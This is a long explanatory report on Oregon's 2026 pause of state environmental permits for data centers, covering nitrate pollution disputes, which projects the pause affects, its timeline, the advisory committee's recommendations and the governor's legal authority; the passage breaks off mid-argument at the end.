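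In March 2026, Amazon Data Services agreed to pay $20.5 million to settle residents' claims over its data centers. According to OPB's *Federal judge clears path for Eastern Oregon nitrate pollution lawsuit* (2026), the settlement still needed court approval in June, and Amazon denied contributing to the nitrate contamination. A federal judge allowed a conspiracy claim to go to trial against food processors and Portland General Electric, an electric utility. Residents accuse them of sending high-nitrate wastewater to the Port of Morrow, a public port district, knowing the port would dispose of it improperly.

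Food & Water Watch's *Hundreds of Oregonians Rally to Demand Data Center Moratorium* (2026) goes further, claiming that data centers have "supercharged" the contamination. Data centers can worsen the contamination, but neither the page nor Amazon's settlement, in which the company admits nothing, gives figures for how much nitrate they have returned to the ground.

Kotek has not always been strict on this issue. By February 2025, she had signed an executive order that let the Port of Morrow put more nitrate-rich wastewater on farm fields (Sierra, 2025, *Federal nitrate pollution lawsuit against Eastern Oregon farms moves forward*).

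### Why the letter covers cities and counties

Kucinski named six cities with data centers connected to their sewers: Portland, Hillsboro, The Dalles, Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla. All but Portland are in the areas that, by DEQ's count, have 35 of the 39 permitted campuses. He did not say how many of those campuses are connected to city sewers.

Kotek's pause covers companies' own permits and also city and county permit requests made "to accommodate data centers", in OPB's words. Without the clause on city and county requests, a developer could have avoided the water part of the pause by connecting to a sewer. The developer would usually still need an air permit for its generators, so the clause matters most for a company that already has one or can do without one.

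The clause has a gap, because a city with spare capacity under its existing permit may be able to accept a new data center without asking DEQ to change the permit. The city would still need DEQ to approve the engineering plans for any new sewers or treatment works before construction, but that approval is not one of the four permits in the letter, and the published accounts do not mention it. When a sewer project in Umatilla went ahead without this review, DEQ held the city responsible as the permit holder for the treatment system.

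The clause may also leave out ports. The Port of Morrow is neither a city nor a county, so the clause as OPB describes it would not apply if the port asked DEQ to change its permit to take more data center wastewater. DEQ could still decide that the request went against the purpose of the letter.

### How the cities have responded

Umatilla has objected most strongly. On 20 October its city council declared an emergency over the threat of financial loss. The city is worried about losing income it had expected, not about a current shortage of money. City officials put the cost of the pause at $2.5 million a year in tax payments and $12 million in water infrastructure, according to OPB's *Eastern Oregon governments petition court to lift Kotek’s data center pause* (2026). Megaw (2026) reported in *Eastern Oregon City Warns Data Center Freeze Could Cost Homeowners Tax Relief* that the city might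 have to cancel the water projects, which developers were to pay for.

Mary Cahill, a resident, told the council she was concerned about how much the city was spending and wondered whether it had become too reliant on data centers. On 11 November the city and Umatilla County asked a circuit court to order DEQ to resume processing data center permits.

City officials in Hillsboro, by contrast, support the effort to slow and regulate data centers, according to OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026).

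A city may know little about the wastewater it accepts. In a 2017 email, an Amazon representative refused to give Hermiston's city manager, Byron Smith, data on the company's wastewater unless the city signed a non-disclosure agreement. Oregon Rural Action obtained the email through public records requests and released it in November 2026. The group also found that Umatilla, Umatilla County and seven other local governments had signed such agreements with Amazon. Amazon has since committed to stop using them.

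This kind of secrecy makes it harder for a city to reassure its residents, because it can't publish the figures. It also makes DEQ's work harder. Kucinski described the source water and the additives as the main challenges in permitting data center wastewater, and asked companies to be transparent.

### Where DEQ stops work

DEQ spokesperson Antony Sparrow told OPB in November that during the pause, staff keep working on a draft permit until it reaches the public comment stage, and then stop. Umatilla's city manager, David Stockdale, had described the same arrangement a few weeks earlier, according to Megaw. A company can therefore get much of the technical review done during the pause, but the public will probably have to wait until July to comment.

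How this applies to cities is less clear. Kotek's instruction on their permits was to stop processing applications, which would normally rule out work on a draft. In OPB's report, Sparrow did not distinguish between a company's application and a city's.

### When a city renews its permit for ordinary reasons

Cities have to renew their wastewater permits periodically whether or not they serve data centers. DEQ's public statements and the published accounts of the letter don't make clear whether the agency may process a renewal for Hermiston if the city already takes water from a data center but has no plans to take more.

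The phrase "to accommodate data centers" suggests that a city may still renew its wastewater permit, because the renewal would let it keep treating everyone's sewage. Under a broader reading, the few data centers that use Portland's sewers would be enough to stop the city from renewing its permit, and Kotek is unlikely to have intended that. DEQ would find it harder to judge a city's request for a higher limit to serve both new houses and a new data center. It would have to refuse the whole request, split it or decide which purpose mattered more.

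A delay might not harm the city much. DEQ often lets an old permit continue while it works on a new one. The previous version of 100-J was due for renewal in 2001, and DEQ kept it in force for more than twenty years. *Individual National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES) Permits Backlog* (Feldon, 2025), a report to the Environmental Quality Commission, covers the agency's backlog of individual permits. A city that applied on time could probably keep running its plant under the old limits, but it could not count on getting higher ones.

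### Registration under a general permit

DEQ issued the current 100-J permit in April 2024, so a company could argue that its registration does not require the agency to issue a new permit. But DEQ does have to act, since it sends existing users an assignment letter when it moves them to the renewed permit, according to its *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Permit Renewal Fact Sheet*. If DEQ treats that letter as a permit, it can withhold the letter from a new data center.

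Sparrow's description of when DEQ stops work does not settle how the pause applies to registrations under 100-J. The public commented on that permit in 2023, before DEQ renewed it, and its registration steps do not include another comment period, so an official who followed the description literally would never reach the stopping point. DEQ will probably still withhold new registrations, because the letter covers NPDES permits and, as far as the published accounts show, makes no exception for general ones.

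The pause may delay a new applicant very little under this permit. A new facility has to apply at least 180 days before it discharges anything. A company that applied on 6 December 2026 could not start discharging before 4 June 2027, less than four weeks before the pause ends.

Oregon DEQ's *100-J General NPDES Permit* requires most existing users to apply for the renewed permit by 31 May 2027, which falls during the pause. A data center that meets this deadline keeps its old coverage until DEQ makes a decision, and if it is not expanding, the pause should not affect it.

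### The construction stormwater permit

Oregon uses a general permit called 1200-C to regulate rainwater runoff that carries mud from building sites into streams. A developer whose site may drain to surface water has to register before disturbing the land, according to Oregon DEQ's *General Permit National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Stormwater Discharge Permit*, an edition valid until December 2020.

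The 1200-C is an NPDES permit for stormwater from building sites. It is unrelated to servers or cooling, but the phrase "construction and/or operation" in McNamara's account of the letter would cover it because the permit is relevant to construction.

There are also reasons to think Kotek did not mean to include the 1200-C permit. Her office told OPB that she had paused "certain air and water permits", which implies that some would continue. Kucinski's list of options for data centers did not include 1200-C. New York's pause on data center permits, which began in July 2026, may cover stormwater permits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). Neither DEQ nor the governor's office has publicly settled whether Oregon's pause covers 1200-C.

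McNamara's wording makes the broader reading slightly more likely. Which reading is correct may matter little to a developer without an air permit, since it can't build the data center yet. But a developer that already has its air permit and sends its cooling water to a city sewer might need only a 1200-C registration to start work. If DEQ withholds the registration, the developer can't level the ground.

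## Which projects are stopped and which can go on

The permit pause stops new or expanding data centers that still need a permit from DEQ. Developers of all other projects can go on building.

None of the news reports on the pause cites a DEQ list of the paused applications. For most of the projects Oregonians are arguing about, whether the pause stops them therefore has to be inferred from the letter and from what DEQ has told reporters.

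### The three conditions

There is no settled definition of a data center. ECOnorthwest and the Weldon Cooper Center count about 111 in Oregon, while other estimates exceed 140. OPB's *Data centers proposed on federal land in Eastern Oregon, Western states* (2026) attributes the gap to the difficulty of defining one. Oregon DEQ's page about Amazon's PDX-4 site describes the facility's "principal use" as storing, managing and distributing electronic data. A test based on principal use would cover Amazon's campuses and leave out most buildings that just contain some servers. The published accounts do not show that DEQ has adopted this test or any other.

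The pause applies only to new or expanding projects. Companies that keep running their existing data centers without expanding them can go on testing generators and draining cooling water under the permits they have.

Some data centers also need no DEQ permit. The telecommunications company Lumen owns six in Oregon, including one in Bandon, on the southern coast, according to OPB's *Fiber, broadband projects by Oregon highways on hold* (2026). DEQ's list of 39 permitted campuses has none on the coast, so Lumen's generators in Bandon are probably under the 3,000-horsepower limit. Another company could probably build a data center with generators under that limit during the pause.

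### How far along a project is

For a large data center, the outcome depends mostly on how far its permits have got.

A company that already has its permits can finish building, and there may be a good deal of such work. According to Loyd's figures, the backup power that DEQ has permitted rose by 447 megawatts between 2025 and 2026, equal to about 180 generators of average size. Some of those generators are probably for buildings that companies have not finished or have not started.

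DEQ keeps processing the applications it already has until the draft permit is ready for public comment, so the delay for many projects is shorter than the nine-month pause. Suppose DEQ finishes a draft on 1 March 2027. Without the pause, a 35-day comment period could end on 5 April. With it, the draft waits until July and the comment period ends on 5 August at the earliest, four months later. If DEQ would not have finished the draft before July anyway, the pause may not delay the project.

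A company that has not yet applied for a permit can still apply, buy land, sign contracts and seek local approval. The pause makes these steps riskier because the Legislature may change the rules before the company gets its permit.

### Amazon's proposed data center at Boardman

The clearest case is a data center that Amazon wants to build in the Boardman area. In early September 2026, DEQ opened a public comment period on a proposed air permit for it, as Sierra reported. Amazon needs that permit before it can build, and Feldon, DEQ's director, decides whether to issue it.

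The news reports call Amazon's facility "hyperscale" but don't give its size or number of generators. If it had 60 to 100 generators, in line with the state average and Amazon's PDX-4, it would have roughly 150 to 250 megawatts of backup power. That is only a guess based on comparable sites, and the facility could be smaller or much larger.

Sierra wrote on 10 September that the comment period for this application had opened earlier that month, so the minimum of 35 days would have ended between 6 and 15 October. Kotek wrote to Feldon at DEQ on 9 October, just as the agency would have been starting to review the comments before making a decision.

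Before the pause, dozens of residents wrote to DEQ to ask for an in-person hearing, and 700 people signed a petition for one, according to Oregon Rural Action. Ten requests are normally enough to require a hearing, so DEQ should hold one if it takes the application further. It may not do so before July. The published reports give no hearing date, and DEQ's practice of stopping at the comment stage suggests a hearing would have to wait too.

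The air permit was still under review in mid-October, according to The Corvallis Advocate. Oregon Rural Action said then that the pause "could impact" the project, and DEQ's later account of its practice makes an impact much more likely. The reports published through mid-November do not mention a decision on the permit.

The pause does not reject Amazon's application. If the pause ends in July 2027 and the Legislature has not changed the law, DEQ could resume work on the same draft, hold the hearing and issue the permit. Amazon would be ahead of companies whose drafts had not yet gone out for comment.

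### Four projects in Umatilla

The city of Umatilla has four data center projects in development. According to Megaw, one is about two-thirds of the way through permitting, another is about halfway through, and the other two are under contract.

The delay for the two projects in permitting depends on when their drafts are ready for public comment and on how much of the remaining work is DEQ's rather than the city's. Megaw's account does not separate DEQ's work from the city's. The projects under contract will probably lose the least time, if the developers stay interested.

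The city nevertheless says the effects could last two years or longer. That is possible if developers cancel projects or invest elsewhere, but the pause itself lasts less than a year.

### Amazon's 1,000 acres

Earlier in 2026, Amazon bought more than 1,000 acres near Boardman. The land could become the site of Oregon's first "exascale" data center, apparently one larger than hyperscale (OPB, 2026, citing The Oregonian). It is unclear whether the facility with the proposed air permit would be on this land.

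If it would not, the pause has little immediate effect on the purchase. Amazon doesn't need a pollution permit to own land, and it can keep designing the site. It could not start building a large campus there without an air permit, but a development of more than 1,000 acres would take years anyway. The law that the Legislature may write in 2027 is a bigger risk to Amazon than a delay of a few months.

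### The Salem site

Kotek canceled the Salem land sale in July, but it was unclear whether she could stop the $5 billion data center. Dake reported that it was also unclear whether she had fully ended the land deal.

If the developers of the Salem project found private land, the state-land pause would no longer apply. But a data center that expensive would almost certainly have enough generators to need an air permit, which DEQ could not issue under the October letter until at least July 2027. The reports do not mention an application to DEQ for the project, so the pause may not affect the developers yet.

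### Copia Power's two projects

Copia Power, a California company that develops energy and data center projects, wants to build the Charlestown Data Center and Battery Energy Storage System on 106 acres of federal land near Hermiston. The project would be the first data center on federal public land in Oregon. Copia applied to the Bureau of Land Management, which manages the land, several months after President Trump's July 2025 order to speed up data center development. It submitted its latest draft plan on 8 May 2026, OPB reported.

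Because the site is federally owned, the state-land pause does not apply to it, but the permit pause probably does. Private companies on federal land generally have to follow state pollution rules. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that federal law did not automatically bar a state from requiring an environmental permit for a private mine in a national forest.

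Copia still needs approval from the Bureau of Land Management, and the pause doesn't stop the federal review. If that review lasts beyond July, the pause might not delay the project. The data center might not need an air permit if its batteries replaced diesel generators entirely, but the published accounts don't describe its backup power.

Copia's other project is a 237-megawatt stand-alone battery storage facility on 40 acres near Irrigon, in Morrow County. A Copia subsidiary asked the county for an initial meeting in December 2024 and filed its application in late September 2026. The records do not show a link between the battery facility and the Hermiston data center, according to OPB's *Company known for building data centers eyes battery farm site* (2026). The county was still reviewing the application in early November.

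The permit pause should not stop the battery facility, because it is not a data center. Data centers may later use its power, but accounts of the October letter do not extend the pause to every project that might serve one. OPB's *Morrow County data center growth brings both promotion and pushback* (2026) reported that county commissioner Gus Peterson hopes the facility will help data centers rely less on diesel generators. If he is right, delaying it would lead to more air pollution.

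### A routine permit for an operating data center

PDX-4 has been running since 2013, and DEQ was still doing permit work on it shortly before the pause. In December 2025, DEQ approved the site's assessment of health risks from toxic air pollutants. It then told Amazon to apply for a Cleaner Air Oregon permit by 16 January 2026.

Work on permit renewals and added health conditions for existing data centers should continue, because it does not make the sites larger. Stopping it would also be counterproductive, since the generators would keep running while DEQ delayed a permit meant to control their risks.

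The pause is harder to apply to a renewal that also adds generators. DEQ could renew the existing permit and postpone the expansion decision until July, or it could hold the whole application. Splitting the application would better fit the accounts of the letter, which describe a pause on new and expanding data centers, with no mention of closing existing ones.

### A server building at a hospital or factory

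A hospital or factory may want a separate building for its own servers. If the site's emergency engines already exceed the 3,000-horsepower limit, adding even a few generators could require a new or modified air permit. Whether the pause applies to that permit would then depend on whether the building counts as a data center.

Hillsboro dealt with this problem in its own 120-day moratorium, which the city council adopted on 27 July. City of Hillsboro's *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026) explains that the measure covers data centers only as a "primary use" of a site. A data center is a primary use if it accounts for any of the following:

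- more than 20% of the floor area of the site's buildings;
- more than 20% of the original construction value;
- more than 20%, or more than 20 megawatts, of the site's electrical capacity.

Hillsboro's moratorium would not cover a 15-megawatt server building added to a factory with 100 megawatts of electrical capacity, as long as the building also stayed under the limits for floor area and value. It would cover a stand-alone data center of only 5 megawatts, because the data center would take up the whole site.

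The published accounts of the October letter contain no such test. DEQ would probably let a hospital's server room go ahead, since Kotek wants time to decide on policy for the data center industry and a hospital is not part of that industry. It is less clear whether DEQ would allow the 15-megawatt building at the factory, because the building would need about as much backup power as a small commercial data center, and a company could try to get around the pause by attaching a data center to another business.

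Kotek's letter, as reporters describe it, does not name battery storage, whereas Hillsboro's moratorium does. This is another reason to think that Copia's battery facility can proceed.

### The cases together

Most of the entries below are inferences. DEQ has described its general practice to reporters, but the published accounts include no agency ruling on any of these cases.

| Case | Likely effect until July 2027 | Basis |
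|---|---|---|
| Amazon's proposed data center at Boardman | Stopped at the comment stage | Strong inference from DEQ's stated practice |
| Umatilla's two projects in permitting | Move ahead to public comment, then stop | DEQ's stated practice |
| Umatilla's two projects under contract | Can prepare and apply, but cannot get new permits | Inference |
| Amazon's 1,000 acres near Boardman | Planning continues; a large campus cannot start without a permit | Inference |
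| Salem data center, if it moves to private land | Cannot get a new air permit | Inference |
| Copia's data center near Hermiston | Federal review continues; state permits wait | Inference |
| Copia's battery facility near Irrigon | Continues | Inference |
| Large data center with all its permits, not yet built | Continues | Inference |
| Routine permit for an operating data center | Continues | Inference |
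| Server building at a hospital or factory | Depends on how DEQ defines a data center | Unsettled |

A project not covered by the permit pause may still face a local ban. North Plains, a small city near Hillsboro, once considered setting aside 100 acres for data centers. Its council has voted unanimously to begin the process of permanently banning them, Megaw reported.

### What happened with the fiber-optic permits

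An agency may hold up a project when it can't tell whether the project is covered, as happened under the separate state-land pause. Kotek's chief of staff had told agencies to stop work on requests that included "data center-related easements". The Oregon Department of Transportation, which controls the land beside state highways where companies bury fiber-optic cable, put at least 20 applications on hold.

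Zayo and Lumen each filed nine of the cable applications, and Intermountain Infrastructure Group filed the other two. Their cables connect data centers but also carry traffic for mobile phone companies and other businesses. Zayo's applications include routes between Morrow and Multnomah counties, and one of Lumen's routes leads to Lincoln County, on the coast, far from the large data center clusters.

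The department put the applications on hold before asking the companies what the cables were for. Officials had little information about their purpose. The department's spokesperson, Kevin Glenn, told the Capital Chronicle that the large amount of conduit "strongly indicated a potential connection to data centers". The department set no deadline for an answer, so the length of the delay depended partly on the companies.

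By mid-October, Kotek's office was saying that no state agency was considering a data center on state land. Both accounts can be true, because the office's statement did not cover cables. But the pause was affecting companies that the office did not count.

DEQ should have less trouble telling which of its own permits are for data centers, because an air permit application usually shows whether the generators will serve one. It may be harder to tell when a city wants to expand a sewage plant for several kinds of customer, or when a power company wants to build a plant that will supply data centers among other customers. The transportation department's example suggests that cautious officials will hold an unclear application until someone explains it.

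### What the pause might cost

The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objected to the hold on the fiber applications. Khara Boender, its West Coast director of government affairs, said that stopping work "midstream on projects that have followed the process" sent a worrying signal to investors. She was talking about the state-land pause, not the October letter, but her argument applies at least as well to Amazon's application at Boardman, which had reached public comment before the rules changed.

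Amazon's warning about losing thousands of construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones referred to the letter itself. ECOnorthwest's figures help to judge the scale of that claim, although, as McNamara points out, they cover existing operations and do not measure the effect of the pause. In the firm's model, 2,630 people work directly in Oregon's 111 data centers, or about 24 per facility. At that rate, 300 permanent jobs would require about a dozen new facilities, or fewer if they were as large as Amazon's usually are. Amazon therefore seems to be counting several projects, not just the one with a proposed air permit.

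The construction figure is harder to compare. ECOnorthwest found that building data centers had directly created about 3,900 jobs and $980 million in labor income. That is about $251,000 a job, far more than most construction workers earn in a year, so the income probably covers several years of work. If Amazon means 2,000 construction jobs, its claim is about half the number ECOnorthwest found for the whole state. The claim could be right if it includes projects planned for years ahead, but then "eliminate" is too strong, because a nine-month pause would end those jobs only if Amazon built elsewhere or the Legislature adopted lasting restrictions.

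A delay can still hurt workers and towns. Construction crews at a large campus often move from one building to the next, so a gap of several months could force them to look for other work. Towns that expected payments from developers also have to wait.

Local estimates of the investment at risk vary widely. The city of Umatilla and Umatilla County told the court that the pause threatened to drive away more than $1.2 billion in private investment still under negotiation, OPB reported. A headline on *Oregon city declares state of emergency over data center ban* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the private funding under threat at $5 billion. The two figures may count different projects. The $1.2 billion is the petitioners' own estimate of unsigned deals, so it is best read as an upper limit on the possible loss from those negotiations.

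Data centers also cost the public money. Dake reported that Oregon's tax breaks for existing data centers come to more than $400 million a year. That is about a third of the $1.17 billion in annual labor income that ECOnorthwest attributes to their operations, including suppliers and workers' spending. The comparison is rough because data centers also pay some taxes and fees, but counting only jobs leaves out the tax breaks.

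Oregon Rural Action's response to Amazon was mostly about issues other than jobs. Lay told OPB that he hoped lawmakers would use the pause to regulate the industry's use of water and electricity and its non-disclosure agreements. The group did not give reporters its own estimate of jobs.

Residents may also be unable to check local estimates of what their governments would gain from a deal until long after the pause ends, because of agreements that Umatilla and Umatilla County signed with Amazon. According to Oregon Rural Action, the agreements renew automatically every three years and stay in force for five years after either side ends them.

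## How long the pause lasts and what could end it

The permit pause began on 9 October 2026 and is due to end on 1 July 2027, 265 days later. OPB reported that Kotek called it a "time limited pause" in the October letter, so DEQ should be able to resume issuing permits then without further instruction from her. The published accounts mention no procedure for extending the pause and no event that would end it early. Kotek could still extend it or end it early, presumably by writing to DEQ again.

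The state-land pause ends on the same day, unless the governor or the Legislature takes statewide action first, according to the Oregon Governor's Office.

Kotek probably chose 1 July because of the legislative calendar, though none of the accounts gives her reason. The 2027 session begins on 19 January, according to OPB's *‘I’m back to work’* (2026). Oregon's constitution limits sessions in odd-numbered years to 160 days, so lawmakers have to finish by 27 June unless two-thirds of each chamber vote for a five-day extension. The pause ends four days after that deadline, on the same day Oregon's next two-year budget starts.

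### The advisory committee

Kotek imposed the pause partly to give herself time to study the Data Center Advisory Committee's recommendations. The committee submitted its final report on 2 December, almost seven months before the pause ends.

The committee's task was to recommend a "comprehensive regulatory framework" that would allow economic development while keeping utility costs and environmental damage in check. The state's page, State of Oregon's *Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee*, lists seven members:

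- Margaret Hoffman, of the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, co-chair
- Michael Jung, an energy and climate policy professional, co-chair
- Dan Dorran, chair of the Umatilla County commission
- Greg Dotson, associate professor at the University of Oregon
- Bill Edmonds, adjunct professor at the University of Portland
- Tim Miller, director of Oregon Business for Climate
- Jean Wilson, operating partner at the investment firm Sandbrook Capital

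Newsberg (2026) adds that Wilson is a former president of the nonprofit Oregon Environmental Council. None of the listed jobs is at a data center company, but Dorran's county has gone to court to lift the permit pause.

The committee met seven times between February and August and held more than nine hours of separate public listening sessions. In January, Kotek wanted the report by October at the latest, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Convenes Statewide Data Center Advisory Committee*. By September, the deadline had moved to the end of the year.

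The committee's assignment also changed. It was supposed to produce a cost-benefit analysis of data centers by mid-September, but Kotek told it to summarize what it had learned instead, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Key Oregon Data Center Report Raises More Questions than Answers* (2026). The resulting 20-page document of "preliminary learnings and questions", dated 10 September, contained more considerations than conclusions. The public could comment on it until 24 October, so Kotek imposed the permit pause while the committee was still collecting comments and before it had recommended anything.

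The final report is more definite. McNamara (2026), in *State Advisers Urge Oregon to Cut Data Center Tax Breaks in Half*, lists these recommendations:

- cut current tax incentives by 50% for all future data centers, and limit how long they last
- charge a school support fee equal to 30% of the property tax a company would owe without incentives
- bar public bodies and officials from signing non-disclosure agreements that hide a data center's effect on public resources
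- require companies to name their ultimate parent in every state and local permit application
- publish monthly figures for each data center's water intake, consumption and wastewater
- set up an Oregon Data Center Office, funded by the industry

The tax changes could be expensive for developers. Suppose a company is fully exempt from a property tax bill of $10 million a year. If the exemption were halved, it would owe $5 million. If the school fee also applied, it would owe another $3 million.

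Focal News' *Oregon Data Center Advisers Urge End to Secrecy* (2026) reports that the committee wants to protect prime farmland and require data centers to use 100% clean energy.

These are mostly terms on which companies could build, and McNamara's account mentions neither the permit pause nor a statewide moratorium. Newsberg's headline in August noted that the advisers would not use the word "moratorium". The report changes no law by itself, so it does not end the pause. But it leaves Kotek with only one of her two original reasons for continuing the pause, which is to give the Legislature time.

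### The election

A new governor could have dropped the pause in January. Kotek's Republican opponent, Christine Drazan, opposed an "arbitrary moratorium" and said she would keep the enterprise zone tax breaks that data centers use. But OPB reported in August that she also thought Oregon had "done more than its fair share".

Kotek's record was also mixed. As a state representative in 2012, she voted for a bill that limited how the state taxes data centers in enterprise zones. In 2026 she first supported a package that would have expanded access to those zones, but after a backlash she instead backed the temporary suspension of tax breaks in House Bill 4084. Even after she endorsed local moratoriums, she said in a television interview that she thought Oregon should have data center growth "over time".

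Kotek won the election on 3 November. She led by more than 8 percentage points with most votes counted, and Drazan conceded on 6 November, as VanderHart (2026) reported in *‘I’m back to work’*. The result makes an early withdrawal much less likely. Kotek, who set the pause's end date, will still be governor when it arrives and can decide then whether to extend the pause.

### What the Legislature might pass

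At her first press conference after the election, Kotek asked lawmakers for a bill on data center standards and oversight within 60 days of the start of the session, OPB reported. The session starts on 19 January, so the 60 days end on 19 March. She did not make clear whether she expected lawmakers to pass the bill by then or only to be advancing it.

OPB's report of the press conference does not mention the moratorium Kotek called for in September. She may still want one, but a bill on oversight and standards could instead set conditions for new data centers and let building resume. Kotek had said earlier that her legislation would cover energy, water and labor standards. Her spokesperson Luke Harkins told the Capital Chronicle that other parts would follow once the committee finished.

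Kotek had not released details of her plan by 29 November, but more than a dozen legislators had drafted or backed rival plans, according to Focal News' *Oregon Lawmakers Race to Regulate Data Centers* (2026). Four Democrats plan a bill to pause large new data centers for three years.

Lawmakers have good reason to pass a law on data centers, since 71% of Oregonians viewed them negatively in DHM Research's July poll. But a governor's support does not guarantee that a bill will pass. A large road-funding bill failed in 2025 after legislative leaders waited until the end of the session to introduce it. Critics blamed Kotek for not taking the lead, and she now says she will not "stand back and wait for the Legislature to figure it out".

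### A possible gap after 1 July

Even if the Legislature passes a data center law on time, the pause could end before the law takes effect. Under Oregon's constitution, a new law generally cannot take effect until 90 days after the session ends. If a bill gives no effective date, state law sets it at 1 January of the following year. Lawmakers can avoid the wait, and often do, by declaring an emergency in the bill.

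The table assumes that the session ends on 27 June.

| Kind of bill | Earliest start | Gap after 1 July |
|---|---|---|
| Declares an emergency | When Kotek signs it | None, if she signs by 1 July |
| No emergency, but sets the earliest date allowed | 26 September 2027 | 87 days |
| No emergency and no date | 1 January 2028 | Six months |

A bill that does not declare an emergency could not take effect until late September, even if Kotek signed it in March.

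The constitution does not allow an emergency clause in a law that regulates taxes or exemptions. If lawmakers put the committee's tax changes and a moratorium in the same bill, the moratorium could not take effect immediately either. They could avoid this delay by passing the moratorium as a separate bill.

The permit pause ends on a fixed date, so it could run out about 12 weeks before a new law replaced it. This gap matters less for the tax breaks, because House Bill 4084 suspends them until 90 days after the legislative session, almost exactly when a new tax law could start. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that date could be in autumn 2027 or later.

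A company could get a permit during those weeks only if its application was nearly finished. If DEQ published a draft permit on 1 July, the 35-day comment period would end on 5 August, and the agency would then have 52 days to decide before 26 September. Amazon's Boardman application would be ahead of others.

### One application, from filing to decision

If a company applied to DEQ on 16 November 2026 for an air permit for a new data center, DEQ's staff would work on the application during the pause until a draft permit was ready for public comment.

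The effect on the company depends on how long the draft takes, which varies with the size of the site and how often DEQ has to send the application back for corrections. The table covers three drafting times, assuming a 35-day comment period, no hearing and six weeks for DEQ to consider the comments and decide.

| Draft ready | Decision without the pause | Decision with the pause | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
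| After 4 months, on 16 March | 1 June 2027 | 16 September 2027 | 107 days |
| After 6 months, on 16 May | 1 August 2027 | 16 September 2027 | 46 days |
| After 8 months, on 16 July | 1 October 2027 | 1 October 2027 | None |

A slow application might lose no time, while one that was ready for comment on the day of the October letter would lose the full 265 days.

A queue could make the delays longer than this, because every draft that DEQ finishes during the pause becomes ready for comment on the same day, when the pause ends. Suppose six drafts are waiting on 1 July, one more arrives each month, and DEQ has enough staff to send out two a month. The first six would take until the end of September, so a draft finished on 16 July, after the pause ended, would not go out until October. DEQ would need about six months to clear the queue.

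These numbers are only illustrative. DEQ could shorten the queue by moving staff from other permits or by drafting from its standard template.

Water permits may take longer because DEQ already had a backlog of individual NPDES permits before the pause. A data center that needs both an air permit and an individual water permit has to wait for the later of the two.

A city that needs a new wastewater permit for a data center could lose more time than a company that needs an air permit, because Kotek told DEQ to stop processing such wastewater applications. If DEQ takes that literally, it would not work on the draft permit for a city that applied on 16 November for 227 days. If drafting then took eight months, the draft would be ready in March 2028 instead of July 2027. A company that applied for an air permit on the same day, with the same drafting time, would lose only any time spent in the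 queue.

A new law could also delay applicants by requiring changes to their applications. If the Legislature adopted the committee's disclosure rules and applied them to pending applications, a company might have to add the name of its parent company and new figures for water and power, which would be quick. Stricter limits on water use or a clean energy requirement could force the company to redesign the site and ask DEQ to review it again.

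A permit delay of a few months can delay construction even longer. In the four-month example, the decision moves from June to September, so the company would miss most of the dry season for moving earth and pouring foundations, and might wait until spring.

### How the pause could end

Kotek could end the pause at any time by telling DEQ to resume permitting. She is unlikely to do so before the Legislature has dealt with her bill, since she imposed the pause to make time for it.

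**A court could end the pause early.** The petition from the city of Umatilla and Umatilla County depends on whether the governor had the power to instruct DEQ to pause the permits. A judge could order DEQ to resume work on all data center permits or only on those that affect the petitioners. The state could appeal and ask the courts to put the order on hold in the meantime. The pause has less than seven months left, so it might expire before the courts finish.

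A new statute could replace the pause more than three months early if lawmakers passed it as an emergency bill by 19 March. A bill that set standards could let DEQ issue permits again to companies that met them. A statutory moratorium would keep most projects stopped, but with a stronger legal basis than a letter. The three-year version would last until about 2030.

By default, the pause ends on 1 July and DEQ resumes processing permits under the law then in force. If the Legislature has passed nothing by then, the committee's report will still be only a set of recommendations.

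Kotek would be under pressure to extend the pause if the session ended without a law. An extension would be harder to defend than the original pause, because she would have had the committee's advice for seven months and the Legislature would have had its chance to act. She would have a better case if lawmakers had passed a law that did not take effect until September or January, because a short extension would stop companies from getting permits under the old rules in the last weeks before the new ones applied.

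## Whether the governor can tell the regulator to stop

Kotek addressed the October letter to an official she did not appoint and cannot dismiss. The city of Umatilla and Umatilla County argue in their court petition that she overstepped her authority. But the petition asks for an order against DEQ, so the outcome may depend more on how DEQ must handle an application than on whether Kotek had the authority to write the letter.

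### Asks, directed or ordered

Reporters have not agreed on a verb. The headline of DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* makes the letter a request. OPB first wrote that Kotek "directed" DEQ and later that she "ordered" a pause. The Capital Chronicle chose "ordering", and Megaw used both "requested" and "directive" in the same article. In law these words can describe quite different things:

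| Instrument | Whom it binds | Means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Nobody | None; the recipient may decline |
| Directive to an agency | The agency's officials, within the powers the law gives them | The governor's influence over appointments and budgets |
| Executive order | State agencies, and the public only where the law gives the governor that power | The same influence, plus the courts where a statute backs the order |
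| Agency rule | The agency and the public | Penalties, refused permits and court orders |
| Statute | Everyone, including the governor | The courts |

The letter is best described as a directive. Kotek's office said she "directed DEQ to pause certain air and water permits within the agency's administrative authority", OPB reported. DEQ also treats the letter as binding. Its spokesperson, Antony Sparrow, told OPB that regulators follow the governor's order once a draft permit reaches public comment.

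The letter would still be an instruction even if it were worded politely. When Kotek's chief of staff told agencies about the state-land pause in September, she wrote "please pause work immediately", according to Willamette Week, and the transportation department paused its work.

"Ordered" is accurate in the everyday sense, but it could suggest a formal executive order, which New York's governor used for that state's pause. None of the news accounts describes Kotek's October letter as an executive order. She issued one on health care costs four days later, so she probably chose a letter deliberately.

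An executive order would not have helped Kotek much. In 2020 her predecessor, Kate Brown, used one to tell DEQ and its commission to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Companies did not have to comply until the commission adopted a rule in 2021. The Oregon Court of Appeals struck down that rule in December 2023 because the commission had left required information out of its public notice.

### How the governor's statements could fit together

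In August, Kotek's office said that the state lacked authority to enact a statewide moratorium. On 8 September, it repeated this, adding the word "currently", and announced the state-land pause as one of the "steps within the state's control". Kotek told the rally that day, "This is what I can do right now under Oregon law," KLCC reported. In October, under the same law, she went further by pausing environmental permits for data centers.

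The August statement has a sound basis. Oregon's land-use statutes let cities, counties and special districts adopt moratoriums on construction if they give notice, hold a hearing and make written findings. Those statutes give the governor no such power.

Her office's phrase about "administrative authority" is the only public clue to how it reconciles the two positions. The full argument probably goes like this:

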